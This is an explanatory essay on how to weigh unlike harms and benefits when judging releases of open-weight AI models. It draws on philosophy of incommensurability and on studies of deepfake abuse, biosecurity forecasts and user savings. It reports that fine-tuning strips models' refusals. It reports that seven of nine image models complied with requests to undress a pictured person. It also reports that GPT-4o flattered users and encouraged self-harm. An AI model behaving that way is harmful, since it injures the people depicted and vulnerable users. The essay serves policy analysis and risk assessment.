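# Weighing unlike harms and benefits in judging open AI models

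## The four kinds of stakes, and what it means for values to be incommensurable

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and alter it. Developers, regulators and legislators have to judge whether a particular model should be released this way, which is hard because the consequences are so different in kind. A release may bring cheaper software, new science and more freedom to tinker. It may also bring sexual images of people who never agreed to them, or a slightly higher chance of an engineered epidemic. Philosophers have long argued about choices among goods and harms that share no unit of measurement. Their distinctions matter here because someone who objects that "you can't put a price on dignity"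 may mean several things, which lead to different decisions.

### What publishing the weights changes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven degrees of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. With hosted access, people use the model only through an application or interface, and the weights stay on the company's machines. If the company releases the weights, others can download them and run the model outside its control. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer withholds the training data and code.

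Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It had no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can deter casual users by taking down its copy, but the copies people have already downloaded remain. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later.

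The developer also loses its controls over how the model is used. Users can switch off any filter outside the model, and with some further training on their own examples ("fine-tuning") they can stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The developer can't see what they are doing. The same privacy also helps honest users, such as a hospital that can run the model on patient records without sending them to anyone.

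The usual measure of the harm to attribute to a release is its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what would have happened without it. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, defined marginal risks and benefits together in a 2024 report on models with widely available weights, and set three conditions. The effect must differ in size from that of a similar model with closed weights, be greater than that of other technology, such as search engines or much smaller models, and add to what the weights already in circulation make possible. For example, if a free image editor already produces fake nudes just as well, a second one may add few victims.

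This accounting is sound, though people can abuse it. The NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The *International AI Safety Report* also points out that small increases in risk can each look acceptable and still add up to a large one. For example, ten releases that each add a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster together add about 1 in 1,000, though no single developer has done anything that looks alarming.

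Developers reason this way. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers gave "differential harm" more weight than in the company's earlier releases, because developers can do so little after releasing weights. They also compared their model with existing ones such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. But in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. They advise developers to weigh the added risk of openness against the added benefit, and expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model.

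That advice is reasonable, but it does not tell a developer how to weigh a humiliation against a saving, which is the hard part. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has a similar gap. It calls for "rigorous cost-benefit analysis" instead of an ideological commitment to openness, then concludes that releasing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. Cost-benefit analysis adds up every consideration, but this conclusion reads more like a limit that applies whatever the benefits.

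### Four stakes and two invented releases

The consequences of open weights differ in form as well as in size.

Some stakes are grave wrongs to identifiable people. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares of a real person without that person's consent. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Each victim bears the full dignitary harm, which is a wrong to a person's standing and control over their own body or image, beyond any loss of money or health.

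Other consequences are small gains to very many people, which may add up to an enormous total. Open weights make software cheaper to build and let developers adapt a model to a language or a trade that large companies neglect.

Another kind of stake is the liberty to run a model privately, to modify it, and to make and publish things with it without a company's permission. Adding up what people do with a liberty does not capture its value, because a person who never modifies a model still loses something when nobody is allowed to. Research involves two kinds of stake, since its results are gains to many people and permission to look inside the model is a liberty.

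The last kind is a small chance of a vast loss. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a model with expert-level knowledge of virology, whose public release could let people without that expertise engineer a catastrophic biological weapon. In almost every year, no mass-casualty event of this kind will happen.

Two hypothetical releases show these stakes side by side. All the figures are assumed for illustration, and they are yearly effects compared with not releasing the model.

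Release A is an image-editing model, and its developer has three options.

| Option for Release A | Victims of intimate imagery | Savings to users | Private use and modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2,000 | $40 million, across 200,000 users | Yes |
| Open weights, filtered training data | 600 | $36 million | Yes |
| Hosted access only | 100 | $15 million | No |

Filtering means removing harmful material before training so that the model never learns from it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. But Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when it removes whole technical domains and much less well against simpler tendencies such as toxicity, so it is more realistic to stipulate 600 victims than none.

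Release B is a strong language model. Its open weights add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills one million people. They also save 50 million users $100 each, or $5 billion in total, and let 300 research groups do work that needs the weights. The expected number of deaths from the added risk is 100 a year, but in any actual year the event would kill either no one or one million people.

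In Release A, no option is best on every count. Moving from unfiltered to filtered weights spares 1,400 people and costs users $4 million. Moving from filtered weights to hosted access spares another 500 people, but it costs $21 million and ends all private use and modification. Even without an agreed exchange rate between victims and dollars, the filter looks easy to defend and the move to hosted access looks hard to defend.

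### Lacking a common unit is different from defying comparison

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry, where the Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. Aristotle later applied the idea to values so different that no single unit, such as money, might measure them. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) recommends calling two values incommensurable only when no cardinal scale measures both. A cardinal scale has a unit, as a yardstick does, and so shows how much more of something there is. If sexual dignity and consumer savings are incommensurable, no loss in dollars equals the wrong done to one victim.

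Chang distinguishes weak incommensurability, the claim that no single unit measures all values, from strong incommensurability, the claim that no two values can be measured in the same unit. The weak claim is enough to be a problem for a calculation that converts everything into dollars. The usual argument for it goes back to Kant, who distinguished what has a price from what has a dignity. If the values of a child and a beach holiday could be measured in the same unit, a parent's attitude to losing the child should differ only in degree from their attitude to losing the holiday.

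Incomparability is a different matter and applies most naturally to options. Two options are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them either. (The last clause leaves room for Chang's view that options may be "on a par", comparable although neither is better and they are not equal.)

Options can be ranked even when the values at stake have no common unit. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject points out that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Suppose, in a variant of Release A, that two hosted versions of the model differ only in how many victims they have and how much money they save users. One has 100 victims and saves users $15 million. The other has 2,000 victims and saves them ten dollars more. The version with 100 victims is plainly better, and we can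 see that without putting a price on a violated person's dignity. Dignity and money may well be incommensurable, but anyone can rank these two options, which set one against the other. Incommensurable values therefore do not entail incomparable options.

An easy comparison, such as the one involving ten dollars, does not show that every pair of options is comparable. The case of $21 million together with the loss of all private use is harder. When a choice feels impossible, the cause may be missing information, vagueness in the word "better", or real incomparability, and the person choosing will find it difficult to tell which. Chang doubts that any options are truly incomparable. Joseph Raz thinks that some are, and gives the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The dispute matters because many philosophers hold that if two options are incomparable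 in the respects that matter, no reason can justify picking one over the other.

The terminology in this literature can be confusing. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang holds in the 2013 entry that if weak incommensurability is true, cost-benefit analysis cannot be an accurate way of valuing goods. In the 1997 essay, Chang holds that methods of this type can probably do without a precise common unit, but not without comparability. These claims are in slight tension, but both can be right. A dollar figure for dignity may misdescribe what a victim loses and still put the options in a defensible order, and Aristotle hinted that a stipulated currency might serve for practical purposes. But anyone who uses the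 figure as a tool in this way should check the order it gives against other reasons.

### Better in what respect?

One stick can be greater than another only in some respect, such as length or mass. Chang argues that, similarly, one option can be better than another only with respect to something, which Chang calls the covering consideration. In Chang's example, the judge of a piano competition has to choose between Anastice and Beatrice with respect to musical talent. If the judge prefers Anastice for her looks or her reputation, Beatrice has a fair complaint, because the prize is for musical talent.

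Hosted access is the best of Release A's three options for protecting the people in the images. Unfiltered open weights are best for users' savings, and either set of downloadable weights is better than hosted access for private experiment. These claims are all true, and people can accept them all and still disagree about which option is better overall, because the answer depends on what "overall" means. A company may mean its commercial position, a privacy regulator has a narrower duty, and a legislature answers to both the victims and the users. Their rankings can differ without any of them having weighed the stakes wrongly. A company that defends unfiltered weights by citing download numbers has addressed only adoption, and the victims can make Beatrice's complaint.

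For a public decision, the covering consideration will be something like what the decision-maker owes to everyone the release affects. All four stakes fall under it, but naming it does not settle how much each one counts.

Some philosophers think that even this concedes too much. Bernard Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), called it "utterly baseless" to assume that weighing two considerations requires a common one. He observed that people weigh beauty against expense without treating both as forms of some third thing. Williams may be right about how people think, but his point is less helpful to someone who must defend a decision to strangers, who will want to know what the decision was supposed to achieve.

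Specifying the covering consideration also helps us avoid ranking values in the abstract. Chang describes an emergency-room doctor who could work 20 hours a day saving lives, but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. Although human life surely matters more than a good dinner, the doctor has not weighed them wrongly, because what matters in that choice is a whole life and its balance.

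### Trumping and discontinuity

Some claims about dignity are stronger than incommensurability. James Griffin described two stronger relations between values. One value *trumps* another when any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large. *Discontinuity* is weaker. Enough of one value outranks any amount of the other, but below that threshold the two can be traded off. Laurence Tribe's stock example compares the use of one's limbs with eating chocolate. If limbs trump chocolate, even a little finger outranks all the chocolate in the world. If the relation is only discontinuous, a big toe might outrank any quantity of chocolate while some very large quantity outranks the finger. Griffin suspected that discontinuity occurs between values but trumping never does.

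In Release A, the choice between trumping and discontinuity can change what the developer should do. If protection from sexual violation trumps savings, the 100 victims under hosted access outweigh the $15 million, and would outweigh $15 billion. The developer should then release nothing, unless the liberties at stake justify one of the options. If there is instead a discontinuity, with the threshold set arbitrarily at 1,000 victims, no saving could justify unfiltered open weights. The amount of money would still matter for the filtered and hosted options, because both fall below the threshold.

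Neither relation is the same as lacking a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incommensurable values points out that both are compatible with measuring precisely how much better one thing is than another. Neither is quite the same as a side constraint either, which is a limit on what may be done to people and never enters the sum.

The claim that dignity and money cannot be compared, which people sometimes make to protect victims, does not help the victims if taken literally. If the violation of 2,000 people is incomparable with the loss of $40 million, then it is not worse than that loss, and there is no case for the filter on that ground. Chang makes the same point about friendship. A person who refuses to sell a friend for cash but would gladly give up cash to keep one has ranked friendship emphatically above money. The objector to Release A most likely means trumping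 or discontinuity, and should say which, and where any threshold lies.

### One basic value or several

These disputes rest on an older one over value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to the others or to one master value. Its best-known modern advocate, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, argued in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* that some great goods conflict by their nature, so better planning could not reconcile them. For example, liberty may have to be limited so that the hungry can eat. "We are doomed to choose," Berlin wrote, "and every choice may entail an irreparable loss." A pluralist can hold that dignity and liberty are both basic and still think that some ways of ranking Release A's options are wrong, which distinguishes pluralism from relativism.

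Monists hold that there is one basic value, such as pleasure or well-being, and that everything else matters by contributing to it. They can claim that their view is simpler and goes deeper, since a bare list of values doesn't explain why those things are on it. The pluralist Patricia Marino replies that an explanation with fewer principles is better only if it is true.

The main argument for pluralism is about regret. Williams and Michael Stocker held that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret what the choice gave up. That would be odd if only one value mattered, as monists hold, because the better option would contain more of it. Thomas Hurka replies on the monist's behalf with a case in which one can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. Giving the ten is right, but one may still be sorry that the first person got nothing. The case explains this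 feeling, but if pleasure as such is all that counts morally, the choice involves no moral loss, and Williams and Stocker were concerned with moral loss.

Monists also try to explain why no quantity of small benefits seems to outweigh certain harms. They argue that each additional benefit tends to add less to well-being than the one before, as with eating doughnuts. Griffin thought this explanation was incomplete, since a person may rank some amount of one thing above any amount of another even when the second never loses its appeal.

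For someone deciding about Release A, the dispute between monists and pluralists matters less at first than one might expect. A monist agrees that savings, privacy and protection from abuse are different things, and has to find out how much each contributes to well-being before adding anything up. Dollar amounts alone aren't enough for this, because $200 a year does more for a poor user than for a rich one. The two sides disagree about what can be said after the choice is made. If the filtered weights are released, a monist who judges the total gain large enough can say that the benefits to users more than make up for the wrongs to 600 people. A pluralist may agree that the release was right but deny that anything has made up for those wrongs.

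## Describing each harm and gain in its own terms

Before a monist and a pluralist can usefully disagree about a release, both need to know how many people it affects and who they are, how badly or well each of them fares, how certain these effects are, and how much the open weights add to them. It is best to write these facts down before converting anything into dollars or deaths, because the converted figure hides them. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study from an AI policy research group, estimates that under certain conditions AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year from biological attacks, which it equates to about $100 billion. Someone who sees only the $100 billion can't tell that in almost every year nobody would die, or that the study counts each death as about $8 million.

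### Counting requests, tools and pictures

The relevant measure of harm from intimate imagery is the number of people depicted without their consent. Much of this abuse happens on private computers, where nobody can count it, so researchers count proxies instead.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a July report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Hugging Face's "Spaces", which are free demonstrations that let visitors run a model in the browser. They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the output, and none checked the requests or the uploaded pictures. The researchers then gave each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a plainly worded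 request to undress that person. Seven complied.

To learn what people ask for, the researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked part of the sorting. About 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% targeted a child. Roughly 650 requests, or six in ten of the total, therefore tried to sexualise someone in a picture.

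Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. It may be a lower bound for Spaces of this type, but it is a poor guide to image editing in general, because someone who wants to remove a background has many better-known tools, while someone whom other services have refused has a reason to try an obscure one. Every visitor got an error message, and anyone who reworded the request and tried again would be counted twice. For good ethical reasons, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so nobody knows how many people sent the requests. They acknowledge that some of the people in the pictures may not exist. The experiment is strong evidence that demand is high and that ordinary tools will meet it, but it can't be used to count victims.

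*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted tools for making deepfakes. On Civitai, a site where people share image models, including small add-on files that adapt a general model to one subject, the researchers found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity". Nearly all of these aim at photorealistic pictures of a particular real person, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. The researchers also identified about 2,000 such variants by hand on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 96% depicted women, and none of the descriptions suggested that the women had consented. Some creators needed only 20 photographs of their subject, so anyone with a modest presence online is exposed.

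One downloaded file may produce no pictures or thousands, and many of them will not be sexual, so download counts don't measure the number of victims. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had the tag "nude". These tags probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people and uploaders have a reason to avoid them. Uploading is also concentrated, with one user having contributed 975 of the variants.

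The two studies differ widely on who is at risk. Of the 100 most popular celebrity variants on Civitai, 46 depicted people in film and television and 25 depicted musicians. In the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin collected, only 3.6% concerned anyone recognisable. This is probably because people publish a variant when they expect others to want it, so the published files lean towards the famous. A person who wants to humiliate a classmate does not need to publish anything. A developer who protects only well-known faces would therefore miss most of the people at risk.

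The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) comes closer to the harm itself because it counts images and videos that exist. The foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. In 2025 its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse. They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024, and placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Where analysts recorded the sex of the child, 97% of the images showed girls. The foundation reports the growth in videos as more than 26,000%, which is correct but mostly reflects how few there were in 2024, when the tools for making realistic video were worse. AI material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the foundation handles, but 8,029 is a minimum because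 analysts can't see what offenders keep on their own machines or exchange over encrypted networks.

### What happens to the people depicted

An assessment needs a separate entry for how badly each person suffers, because a count of victims gives them all the same weight. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection of survivors whose childhood abuse was photographed or filmed. Nearly 70% constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. Two-thirds named the endless circulation of the images as a central source of their trauma.

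These people had suffered abuse in person, and the survey can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the abuse. Its percentages therefore don't apply to a woman whose colleague has used an app to undress her in a holiday photograph, though the kind of injury may well be the same. Someone else has a sexual picture of her and can copy it endlessly, and she can never be sure who has seen it. The dignitary harm is this loss of control, which Mara Wilson, a former child actor whose likeness offenders have used in this way, described as "losing control of one's own narrative".

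How long a harm lasts matters too. The foundation describes a survivor it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser attacked her between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained models on the pictures of her abuse and offer the models as free downloads, so strangers can make new scenes that never happened to her. Counting her as one victim in one year would badly misdescribe her situation.

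Deepfakes also harm people who are not depicted in them, by making them afraid that they will be. In a 2024 survey by Girlguiding, a British youth organisation, 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 worried that someone might use AI to fake pictures of them or impersonate them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. In South Korea in 2024, coordinated groups on the messaging service Telegram circulated thousands of fakes of people in the military and at more than 200 schools and universities. More than 80% of the people police eventually arrested were teenagers. Widespread fear is a different harm from being depicted and should be recorded separately.

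The foundation also argues that such material leads some viewers to seek contact with children, but this is the weakest part of its case. The claim relies on a 2021 survey by Protect Children, a Finnish charity, of 5,171 people, in which 44% said that viewing abuse material had made them think about approaching a child and 37% said they had tried to. Self-reports from people who use this material can't show whether viewing it caused the attempts or whether the people most inclined to offend also view the most. The survey also predates realistic AI imagery. The evidence is no better for the opposite claim, that synthetic material serves offenders as a harmless substitute. This harm is therefore best described as unknown but possibly grave.

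### How much open weights add to the abuse

Open-weight models seem to account for a large share of the AI-generated abuse images of children. Casper and colleagues found that offenders mostly use modified open models, which matches what the foundation's analysts see on offenders' forums. Members there prefer models they can run privately and without moderation, and some forums expel anyone who uses a cloud service for this purpose, for fear that the police could trace it. Keeping a model on the developer's servers deters people this cautious.

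Hawkins and colleagues provide the best clue to how much harm a single release adds. In August 2024 the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model that was better than its predecessors and easy to adapt. Uploads to Civitai of model variants depicting celebrities jumped that month, and by December they had reached almost 2,400 a month. Among the variants the researchers examined, 29% of those built on Flux depicted identifiable people, compared with 7% of those built on the older Stable Diffusion models. These figures suggest that the release added harm, but they don't measure how much. Some of the new files will have replaced older ones of the same women, and a second deepfake model of someone usually adds less harm than the first. Closed tools also sometimes fail to prevent this abuse, so some of it would happen even if nobody published any weights.

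The AI Forensics results need careful interpretation because the Spaces ran on Hugging Face's own servers. The researchers documented a hosting company that runs open models with almost no filters, although its own rules forbid sexual content without consent. The company could add filters without recalling any downloaded files. An update of 5 August to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, and the group considers large-scale detection feasible. If the host used it, many casual abusers would presumably give up, and the remaining harm would be the part that depends on downloadable weights.

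For Release A, the stipulated figure of 100 victims under hosted access is based on a host that screens requests and uploads. A free, unfiltered demonstration in the browser is easier to abuse than a download because the user needs only a photograph. Hosted access with no screening could easily produce more victims than the 600 stipulated for the filtered weights. Assessors should therefore state who would host the model and what the host would check.

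### Forecasting an engineered epidemic

The natural way to describe a mass-casualty event is to give its yearly probability and its size. Multiplying the two to get expected deaths is a later step, and some people reject it. There are too few past cases to calculate a frequency, so most of the numbers come from asking people for estimates.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030,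 but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

The institute's next survey suggests that the experts' estimate has not risen to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had reached that level. The median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but people who imagine a future test result seem to give it more weight than people who make their estimates after it has happened.

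Parry and colleagues studied how forecasters reacted to a randomised trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use language models, some with their safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who responded lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

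The trial deserves some weight because it is one of the few pieces of evidence about people working in a laboratory rather than models answering questions. But its percentages represent about five successes in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect. It is also dated, since it used mid-2025 models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that those models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice was part of the reason the novices failed, the result is weaker evidence about the models people can use now.

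Experts disagree about the other part of the reason, practical skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experts who think that equipment, regulated materials and complicated procedures still hinder novices. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also for SecureBio, that the simplest route to misuse takes only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Direct tests could settle some of this, but researchers who ran them might break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so they use harmless stand-in tasks instead. One such study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help, while earlier studies found little or none.

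Forecasters have so far underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Correcting the first error would raise the estimated risk, and correcting the second would lower it. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected only 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. They said they would put the yearly risk at 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Repeating the trial with current models would therefore be very useful to anyone who has to decide about a release.

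Individual estimates varied widely around these medians. In Parry and colleagues' first round, a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after respondents saw the trial and each other's answers. They may have learned from these, or they may just have moved towards the group.

GovAI's estimate of 12,000 expected deaths is narrower, covering only attackers who act alone. The study assumes that AI lets another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Under those conditions, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Dividing the 12,000 deaths by the increase of 0.85 percentage points implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The increase in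 probability and the deaths per epidemic are the figures to keep. Anyone who quotes the estimate should also say how likely they think its conditions are.

### What open models add to that chance

None of these forecasts isolates the effect of publishing weights. The nearest is from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, which asked experts to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That raised their median estimate of the risk to 1.25%. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers also had to keep frontier models closed and defend them against users who try to get around their safeguards, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. The whole reduction should not be credited to closed weights, because screening DNA orders works just as well against someone with an open model, and the survey does not estimate the effect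 of each measure separately.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even then it performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might marginally raise the biological capabilities of open models, and it released the model.

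Others have read the same results with more concern. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The two readings use different baselines. gpt-oss added little compared with the open models already in circulation, but open models as a group had nearly caught up with closed models on that test, so the filters around the closed models were protecting less than before. A score below o3's is also less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists on a troubleshooting test, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

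The gpt-oss study is from August 2025, and open models have improved since. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, examined a much newer open model. But it concerned cyberattacks, so it does not update the estimate for biology.

A margin also lasts for a limited time, because withholding a model delays the spread of a capability only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. Casper and colleagues report that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. On tests of cyber capability, the lag is now four to seven months, down from six to ten during 2025, according to the British institute's figures in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). That paper warns against treating this lag as the time an attacker would have to wait for a substitute, which is the quantity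 that matters but has not been measured.

Suppose another developer would publish an equally capable open model six months after Release B anyway. Release B then adds about 1 in 20,000 in total to the chance of the event, instead of 1 in 10,000 every year, and saves users $2.5 billion in total, instead of $5 billion every year. The harm and the gain have to be measured against the same baseline. People who favour a release sometimes say that the danger is coming anyway and then claim the full benefit, and their opponents can make the reverse mistake.

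Two further facts affect the open-weight share in different ways. Tse and colleagues observe that running and retraining the largest open models takes expensive hardware and considerable expertise, so mostly well-resourced groups are able to misuse them. That makes the lone novice in many of the forecasts a less likely user, at least until smaller models can do the same things. Specialised biological AI tools, however, are already widely available. In one study in the *International AI Safety Report*, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A language model that makes such tools easier to operate could add more risk than its own knowledge of biology suggests, or a capable attacker may have little further need of it.

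Release B's stipulated addition of 1 in 10,000 is too small for any survey of this kind to detect. It is a thirtieth of the 0.3% that the median forecaster gave for all human causes together, and the forecasters disagreed about that total by far more than 1 in 10,000. A developer who enters such a figure for a real model is making a judgement, and should give a range and say what would change that judgement.

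### Savings, science and the freedom to modify

Savings are naturally described by the number of users, how much each saves in a year, and how well off they are. Open weights add the difference in price from closed services, plus the uses that closed providers forbid or neglect, but it is very easy to credit them with the benefits of AI as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the productivity gain from AI at 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces, and most users could get that gain from a closed service.

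Some open models are priced substantially lower than closed ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives advertised prices, though, which may differ from what a user really pays. A company that runs a model itself also has to pay for machines and for people to maintain them. The $100 per user for Release B is a marginal benefit only if it is the gain over the best closed alternative after subtracting those costs.

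Adoption is easier to observe than savings. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that Hugging Face had more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. Hawkins and colleagues found that the two most popular Stable Diffusion models alone had five million downloads a month. Download counts do not distinguish an advertising studio from an abuser, but the models' labels offer a partial check. About 90% of almost 11,000 Stable Diffusion variants, and about 69% of Flux variants, showed no sign of being made for sexual content or for depicting a real person. This is some evidence of wide legitimate use, but it is weaker than it looks because the AI Forensics Spaces also had innocent labels, and most of the requests they received were sexual.

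Who gains is as important as how much. More than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but fewer than 10% do in many poorer countries, and the *International AI Safety Report* finds that current systems mainly benefit well-paid office workers. Open weights could reduce this gap. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most countries and nearly all universities can't afford, but adapting a published one to a minority language costs much less. Tse and colleagues make a similar case and add that defenders against cyberattacks can inspect an open model and run it on their own systems. Their framework gives no figures for any of these benefits, and one of its two sponsors, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open models. The benefits are plausible, but anyone who cites them in favor of a particular release should be able to say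 who would use the model.

The benefit to science can be counted in results that researchers could not have obtained without open models. The clearest examples come from research on AI itself that requires examining a model's internals or retraining it. One is the finding that filtering training data makes a model harder to retrain for harm. Tse and colleagues cite another, that retraining a model on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. Both findings also help people who build closed models, but counting their full value as a benefit of openness is somewhat circular, because part of that value lies in managing a danger that open weights create.

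In biology the gains are larger and harder to attribute to openness. The *International AI Safety Report* describes researchers who used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus that infects only bacteria. No one had designed a genome this way before. Most biological AI tools are open-weight, so openness plausibly helps such work. But AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind model that designs new proteins, can speed up research even though it is available only to selected researchers. The gain from publishing weights is therefore the work that researchers could add if they would otherwise lack access. The virus experiment may also belong in the record twice, as a scientific result and as a sign of what a less careful person might attempt.

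Small uses count too. Bouchaud and Semenzin used Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to sort the requests they had collected so that their colleagues would not have to read them all. A closed model might have sorted them too, if its provider allowed it to process such material.

Assessors can describe the freedom to run and modify a model without a forecast, because they can see from the release what people may do without asking permission. They need to check the licence, since open weights do not guarantee freedom of use. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive conditions. The entry should state which uses become possible and for whom, including people who may never take them up.

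The table gives the unit and the state of the evidence for each of the four stakes.

| Stake | Natural unit | Quality of the evidence | What is known about the open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignitary harm from intimate imagery | People depicted without consent, with how severely and for how long each suffers | Strong on tools and demand, weak on the number of victims; the survivor survey concerns children abused in person | Probably large for images of children; less clear for adults, where poor screening by hosts also matters |
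| Small gains to many people, including research results | Dollars per user per year, by income; results that researchers could not otherwise obtain | Good experiments on AI in general; advertised prices and download counts for open models; individual scientific cases | Only the difference from closed alternatives counts, and few of these figures isolate it |
| Liberty to run and modify | What each person may do without permission | Near certain, from the licence and the files | Nearly all of it, since hosted access removes most of this liberty |
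| Small chance of a mass-casualty event | Yearly probability of an event of a stated size | Forecasts at least 200-fold apart between the lowest and highest quarters of respondents; one randomised trial with very few successes | A small addition for gpt-oss in 2025 by OpenAI's own assessment; uncertain for newer models |

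## Deciding which claims are limits and not weights

Once the four stakes are on record, it helps to decide which claims are limits before weighing anything. Some opponents of a release believe that the harm to its victims is one nobody may inflict on a person, whatever other people gain. Giving that harm more weight would not answer their objection. If they are right, the release's benefits cannot justify it. But treating a mistaken objection as a limit could block useful software and research for no good reason.

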